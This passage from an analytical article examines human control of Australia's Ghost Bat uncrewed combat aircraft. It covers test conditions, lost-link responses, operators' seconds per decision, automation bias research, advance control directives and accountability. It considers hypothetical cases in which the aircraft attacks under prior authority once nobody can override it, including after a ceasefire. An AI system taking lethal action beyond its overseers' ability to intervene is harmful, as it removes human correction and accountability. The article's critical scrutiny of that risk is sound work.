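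Boeing can fairly answer that autonomy means several things. The Ghost Bat flew its patrol, worked out the intercept and determined when it was in range without anyone steering it. But it did not find, recognise or choose its target, and "end-to-end" is a generous description because the first half of the sequence took place aboard a Super Hornet.

The critics' complaint is mostly good news for human control. TurDef's standard for a mature loyal wingman includes its own sensors, its own assessment of threats and "independent engage/no-engage decision-making" under defined rules of engagement. An aircraft that met this standard would make the decisions that many states and campaigners want people to keep. The Ghost Bat's reliance on the Super Hornet kept people involved in the part of the attack where misidentifying the target would have been most serious.

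Australia told the UN that measures taken earlier can provide control even when nobody approves the individual attacks. The missile and bomb tests did not check this claim, because a person approved both attacks. An opponent of Australia's position could therefore accept Boeing's account in full and still oppose an area patrol, in which the software would choose its own targets.

There is also a military reason to expect the Ghost Bat to become less dependent on other aircraft. Ekşi pointed out that the E-7A is a large, airliner-based aircraft that survives by staying well away from enemy fighters. If the Ghost Bat can attack only inside the E-7A's radar coverage, the E-7A may have to fly closer to danger than its crew would like. The Super Hornet in the test flew beside the Ghost Bat, which removes much of the benefit of sending an uncrewed aircraft ahead. Commanders will therefore want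 the Ghost Bat to find targets with its own sensors. According to Newdick and Rogoway, the aircraft in the bomb test already carried an infrared search and track sensor. Boeing has not said whether the sensor was used in that attack, and a sensor for finding aircraft would have been of little use against a fixed ground target. Better sensors would remove one practical obstacle to letting the Ghost Bat choose its own targets, though they would not require it.

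### How favourable the conditions were

Defence called the missile trial "operationally relevant" in a statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. In some respects it was, because the crews flew the types of aircraft they would use in a war, data passed between three aircraft in flight, and the missile was live. The links evidently worked, since the operator's commands arrived and the aircraft fired. But no published account mentions jamming, return fire or a disguised target.

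The amount of human attention was also unusually high. Two crewed aircraft took part in an attack by one Ghost Bat on one target. At the government's target ratio of three uncrewed aircraft to one crewed, there would be a sixth as many crewed aircraft for each uncrewed one as there were at Woomera. The E-7A operator in the test had one shot to approve. Nobody has shown publicly how the quality of approvals changes when several Ghost Bats need them within the same minute.

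The California test was easier still in one way, because people could study its fixed target before take-off. The simulated threats gave the software something to avoid, but Boeing has not described how they behaved or whether they ever forced a choice between keeping the aircraft safe and preserving the operator's view of the target.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a more gradual approach to testing an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A. The service first flew the aircraft with inert weapons to check its handling. It then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, using simulation to make sure the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Finally, it fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Australian shot was more demanding because it destroyed a real drone. The RAAF seems to have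 built up to it too, since photographs from Trial Kareela show a Ghost Bat carrying an inert version of the missile. But the U.S. Air Force stated publicly that it had separately tested whether the aircraft obeyed its operators, and neither Boeing nor Defence has published an equivalent statement about the Ghost Bat.

Both Ghost Bat tests ended with an approval and a release. A test in which the operator withheld approval would reveal more about human control. It would check Boeing's assurance that the aircraft needs authorisation to release a bomb, provided the Ghost Bat had reached a firing position with a valid target and a working weapon. In a harder test, the operator would approve the shot and then cancel it a few seconds before launch, perhaps because the Super Hornet's crew had changed their minds about the target. Such tests cost little because they use up no missile, and Boeing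 may have flown or simulated many of them. Neither Boeing nor Defence has described one in public.

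## Lost links, speed and responsibility

An operator can approve each Ghost Bat attack only while the link to the aircraft works and there is time to decide, and an enemy will try to disrupt the link and shorten the time. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person who supervises an autonomous system needs to know what is happening, have enough time to intervene, and have a way to do so, such as a communication link. The ICRC treats such supervision as a minimum. Even when the link is good, operators can lose track of events or trust the machine too readily.

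### When the link fails

Lost link occurs when an aircraft can no longer exchange messages with its operator. Jamming, distance, faulty equipment or the withdrawal of the aircraft carrying the operator can all cause it. The Aviationist reported that a Ghost Bat could work dozens of kilometres from its crewed partner, and a longer link is generally easier to jam.

Links also fail without enemy interference. According to Inside Defense, a prototype communications gateway lost its connection over an Arizona test range during the first semi-autonomous flight of the XQ-58A, an American uncrewed jet, alongside F-22 and F-35 fighters. U.S. Air Force investigators described a partial link failure on an MQ-9 Reaper that had just touched down normally. The control station lost its uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and the Reaper switched to a preset lost-link program that set its engine.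 Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost $21.5 million. The crew evidently still had a picture, because they saw the camera change from daylight television to infrared. A Ghost Bat operator in the same position could watch an attack and be unable to stop it.

Engineers and planners have to decide beforehand what the aircraft does next. An armed Ghost Bat could respond in at least four ways.

| Response to a lost link | What people have decided | Public statements by Boeing or the RAAF |
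|---|---|---|
| Fly home and land | The route and airfield | None for the Ghost Bat; Boeing says the MQ-25A does this |
| Continue with weapons locked | The area and the task | None |
| Finish an attack that an operator has approved | The target, though nobody can now cancel | None |
| Choose and attack new targets under prior authority | Only the general limits | None |

Flying home is the cautious response to a lost link. According to Boeing's *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026), the tanker's software returns it to its departure airfield and lands it if it loses contact with its operators. Engineers repeatedly cut the connection in tests to check this response. The Ghost Bat may do the same, but neither Boeing nor the RAAF has said so, and Fly Away Simulation, a website for flight-simulator users, noted that the aircraft's lost-link procedures are not public. A tanker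 that goes home is mainly an inconvenience, but if an armed escort went home whenever its link failed, an enemy could remove it from the fight with a jammer.

**Continuing with weapons locked** partly avoids that weakness. The aircraft could distract the enemy or fly back towards the E-7A to regain contact, though it could not send anyone its sensor data. Its software could keep the weapon locked until an operator had reconnected and given a new approval. This looks like a sensible default for human control, and its drawbacks are mostly military.

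If a Ghost Bat loses its link and finishes an approved attack, it resembles an AIM-120 missile after launch, since a person chose the target. However, the delay between approval and attack may be much longer, and a late report that the target is neutral would never reach the aircraft. Under the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, the directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended to ask for more input or break off. A weapon without a link cannot ask for input. Defence has published no equivalent rule for the Ghost Bat.

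An aircraft that attacked new targets under prior authority would be patrolling an area without supervision. NAVAIR has described a rehearsal of the flying part, in which BQM-177A target drones guarded patrol positions for a simulated F/A-18 and responded to approaching simulated enemy aircraft under their existing tasking. This is some evidence that software can carry out earlier orders beyond a remote operator's sight, but NAVAIR did not describe a link failure or any choice of whom to shoot.

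Boeing says the Ghost Bat needed an operator's authorisation to release its bomb. That assurance would be much stronger if the company also said that approvals lapse when contact is lost, because an approval given before the link failed might otherwise still be valid afterwards.

An article published by the Australian Army Research Centre defines autonomy as acting without continuous direction "within constraints and with override", which assumes a working link. If the link were jammed, a Ghost Bat would still have its constraints, but nobody could override it.

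Better equipment would reduce the problem. Boeing told Aviation Week that it was making the Ghost Bat's navigation more resistant to jamming. This helps the aircraft determine its position but does not by itself protect the operator's commands. The Hungarian news site Portfolio described an economic reason for more autonomy. If an uncrewed aircraft needs constant attention from the ground, the work only moves from the cockpit to the control station.

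In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Powell quotes the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who argues that anyone with a link reliable enough for human approval might just as well use a remotely piloted aircraft. This overstates the problem, because software can fly the aircraft between approvals, so the operator needs a connection only at certain moments rather than continuously, as a remote pilot does. But for an approval to be useful, the aircraft or its partners must first send the operator enough information to judge the target, and a competent enemy would jam that exchange.

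### Seconds for each decision

A working link is of little use if the operator has no time to think. The following example uses the Ghost Bat's published top speed and invented distances.

At the heights where fighters usually fly, Mach 0.9 is about 265 metres a second. If a Ghost Bat and an enemy jet fly straight at each other at that speed, the distance between them shrinks by about 530 metres every second, so they close a 40-kilometre gap in about 75 seconds. An operator handling three such engagements at once has an average of 25 seconds for each.

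In practice the operator would have less time, because the Ghost Bat has to fire before the aircraft meet. If it must fire at 20 kilometres, the operator has about 38 seconds in total, or 13 for each engagement.

| Distance when the operator receives the alert | Time until the aircraft meet | Share for each of three engagements | Share if the Ghost Bat must fire at 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 75 seconds | 25 seconds | 13 seconds |
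| 100 km | 189 seconds | 63 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 200 km | 377 seconds | 126 seconds | 113 seconds |

Early detection therefore improves human control more than a faster display could. An E-7A's radar can detect large aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, so detection at 40 kilometres is a hard case, involving a stealthy jet, for example, or one that has flown low to hide. The averages also assume that the operator divides the time perfectly and that no message arrives late.

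In the 2025 trial, one E-7A operator directed three aircraft, one of them simulated, so three is not an extreme number. But that mission involved one target, and nobody has published results for three separate attacks that need approval at the same time.

Devitt explains that practice has limits because training speeds up rules of thumb and drilled reactions, but people cannot speed up careful, deliberate reasoning in the same way. An operator might learn to check three symbols in 13 seconds each, but not to work out why one of them looks odd within a fixed time.

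The operator of an uncrewed aircraft can still gain time by turning it away from a pursuer. If the Ghost Bat flies away at the same speed, the gap stops shrinking. A slow decision might lose the RAAF an aircraft but would not kill a pilot, so commanders can tell operators to hold fire when in doubt. They have much less freedom to do this when the Ghost Bat is protecting a crewed E-7A.

Long patrols create the opposite problem. Devitt expects operators' attention to wane when they watch a system that does very little. She suggests condensing the uneventful periods and alerting people when something changes. For example, operators of the Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed surveillance boat, can take over remotely when a collision threatens. This is sound advice for a boat moving at a few knots, but a Ghost Bat operator might have only 75 seconds to act after 50 quiet minutes.

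### Approving what the software recommends

A hurried operator has a strong reason to accept whatever the software suggests. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, the United States told the UN expert group that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement over the use of force. This is an extreme form of automation bias, and experiments suggest that people are prone to automation bias even when the stakes appear lethal.

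Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, put volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or an ally and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its advice was random, but the volunteers did not know that. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, about two-thirds of the time in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

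The volunteers were not trained military operators, and a memory test leaves people unsure of themselves. An E-7A operator could consult other sensors and colleagues. The result is still worrying because the volunteers had no good reason to trust the robot. The Ghost Bat's software would presumably be right most of the time, so an operator would have more reason to defer to it and less practice at catching its mistakes.

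Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study measured general background, not military training, but it gives reason to doubt that a short familiarisation course would be enough for Ghost Bat operators.

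The value of approving each shot depends on how many errors the operator catches. Suppose the software recommends 500 attacks and gets 2% of them, or ten, wrong. An operator who catches half of the mistakes lets five bad attacks through, while one who catches a tenth lets nine through. Both are "in the loop", but the second operator's approval makes almost no difference. Baker told Powell that there is no real understanding of whether a human in the loop would meaningfully affect outcomes. Defence could answer much of this question, at least for the Ghost Bat, by inserting false recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators reject at different speeds, but no such result is public.

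### Authority given in advance

If nobody can approve each shot, Australia can still argue that people decided enough beforehand. Devitt's "advance control directive" is the most developed public attempt to extend the system of control to such cases. She starts from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive that tells doctors which treatments to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Commanders would do something similar for periods when they cannot intervene in what an autonomous system does. The method has roughly five steps:

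1. A commander works with lawyers and with specialists in simulation, technology and operations. They rehearse the mission in a simulator, slowing fast fights down and speeding long patrols up so that people can follow each decision.
2. The team writes down which actions it permits, their limits, and the conditions that trigger them.
3. A commander with close knowledge of the system signs the directive. More senior commanders need to understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.
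4. During the mission, the software compares what the sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts only within its terms.
5. The system records what it did and sends the record to the commander once contact resumes.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for a Ghost Bat that loses its link on patrol.

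| Devitt's suggested contents | Invented entry for a Ghost Bat |
|---|---|
| Description of the capability | Software version, nose sensor, one AIM-120 |
| Operational context | Open sea, far from airline routes |
| Authorised missions and limits | Attack two listed types of fighter, inside one block of airspace, for ten minutes after losing the link |
| Governance and legal obligations | Conditions from the legal review; current rules of engagement |
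| Commander's goals and attitude to risk | Accept the loss of the aircraft before attacking a doubtful target |
| Lines of responsibility | Boeing for design faults; a named officer for the limits |
| Safety procedures | Lock the weapon after ten minutes and fly home |
| Damaged aircraft | Who recovers the wreckage, and how |
| Records | Sensor data and the basis for each decision |

A document like this would improve on general assurances. It would show an investigator which risks the commander had accepted, and writing it might reveal that nobody had considered, for example, what the aircraft should do about a damaged fighter flying home. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive ought to set out the justification and make someone accountable. She does not endorse any particular autonomous attack.

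The objection to an advance directive for an autonomous weapon is that the people who write it cannot foresee the particular attack. Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is discouraging. She reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the documents cannot anticipate every change. She warns that anyone planning to use autonomous systems in war should take this seriously. She replies that commanders can limit a machine to functions whose results they can accept, and that the machine will keep to what was agreed.

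Limits do little to prevent mistaken attacks when the aircraft lacks information about recent events. Suppose the Ghost Bat in the table loses its link at 10:00 and the two sides agree a ceasefire at 10:05. At 10:08 an enemy fighter of a listed type crosses the block of airspace on its way home. Attacking it would meet every condition in the directive, but nobody who knew about the ceasefire would order the attack. The aircraft would make this mistake because it cannot depart from its directive, which Devitt counts as an advantage.

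The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks. Doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside and notice when the situation is not the one the patient had in mind, but no one can do this for a Ghost Bat whose communications are jammed.

If the authority lasted two minutes instead of ten, a ceasefire or similar surprise would be far less likely to occur during that time. A directive, like Australia's other advance limits, therefore works best for brief periods in empty places. It still could not meet the Red Cross demand for a person able to intervene in time, because it would apply when nobody can.

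### Who would answer for a mistake

In the handover example in the section on orders, three people could each honestly say that someone else was responsible. An advance directive adds more contributors, including the software's designers and the specialists who rehearsed the mission. Critics worry that when many people each make a small part of a decision, nobody is accountable for the whole decision.

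Devitt's own account of blame shows how this could happen. She holds that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were free to decide, knew the circumstances, could act on their judgement and could reasonably have foreseen the result. She calls soldiers who deliberately do wrong "bad apples" and those who have lost the capacity to judge "mad apples". "Cooked apples" are sane, well-meaning people whose role in a complex system is so small that they no longer control what it does, but who can still be blamed for it. An operator with 13 seconds, a symbol and a recommendation could easily end up in this position.

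Devitt replies that a commander who signs a directive after proper preparation accepts responsibility for what the system does under it. She relies on Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who argue that a distant device remains under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. Devitt rejects the approach Australian regulators have proposed for self-driving cars, which makes the company liable while the software drives. In her view, acts of war are political and must be traceable to particular people. Baker similarly says that the commander or operator decides what is ethically appropriate.

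This reply identifies whom to ask, but that person may not be legally punishable. In the law of war, "command responsibility" usually means that a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine is hard to apply here. A commander who prepared a careful directive but was unlucky would probably have committed no offence, although Australia could still be responsible as a state.

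Responsibility for mistakes can be hard to assign with crewed aircraft too. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the US Air Force court-martialled only one officer, a controller aboard the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. Autonomous software can make the problem worse by removing the pilots, whose part in the 1994 mistake was at least easy to identify.

Under Devitt's conditions, the most serious failure would be for a commander to sign without knowing something the engineers knew. She says a commander who is given only partial information, to suit someone else's agenda, does not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. The reply from command therefore works only if test results and known weaknesses reach the person who signs. Defence's 2026 AI policy requires officials to pass on such information when responsibility for a system changes hands, but does not specifically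 require them to give it to a commander who authorises an attack in advance.

The second part of the reply is record-keeping. Australia's 2019 paper calls for an auditable trail of decisions. For a Ghost Bat, a useful trail would include the aircraft's data, what the operator's screen showed and how long each approval took. It could reveal, for example, an operator who approved all 200 recommendations in under three seconds each, and a commander who gave that operator too many aircraft. But if an enemy shoots down an aircraft after its link fails, its latest record is lost. Devitt also accepts that a directive may not fully explain unexpected behaviour by the software.

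Responsibility is even harder to assign in a coalition. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* (early 2024) cites a RAND report that found Australia and Britain differed from the United States over who is responsible for a system. If an Australian commander signed a directive and an American crew had custody of the aircraft when the link failed, the two governments could disagree about who was responsible, so they would need to settle that before the flight.

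### From partial to full autonomy

Joyce, whose article for the Air and Space Power Centre came out a week after the missile test, expects the RAAF to field fully autonomous combat aircraft only in the 2040s. He distinguishes automation, which means following preset rules, from autonomy, which means working out how to achieve a goal in a complex environment. By his definition, most aircraft flying today are automated. He uses "Level 5" only for an aircraft that chooses its flight path, selects targets and attacks them without human intervention.

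To explain why progress may be slow, he notes that driverless cars took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to taxis in Arizona in 2020. He also points to costs, such as about US$1 million for the engine that the Ghost Bat shares with its American rivals, and to commercial firms' lead over armed forces in software and data. He considers the lack of clear, internationally agreed rules on lethal autonomy a significant barrier to deployment.

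The forecast is reasonable for an aircraft that can do everything by itself, but it offers little reassurance about lost links, because attacking under prior authority requires far less than Level 5. The Harpy, a simpler machine, has chosen its own targets for decades. A Ghost Bat that could recognise two types of fighter and stay inside a boundary might be enough for a commander whose E-7A was in danger. TurDef already lists minimal dependence on radar aircraft during fast engagements as one mark of a mature loyal wingman.

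Official language could hide a decision to let the Ghost Bat attack after its link fails. In its 2024 report, the Australian parliamentary subcommittee understood autonomous weapons generally to require a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" to make the decision to inflict harm. But a person on the loop may do no more than decide not to intervene, and cannot intervene at all once the link is lost. Nothing in Defence's published AI policy would make commanders wait until the 2040s before giving the aircraft that authority.
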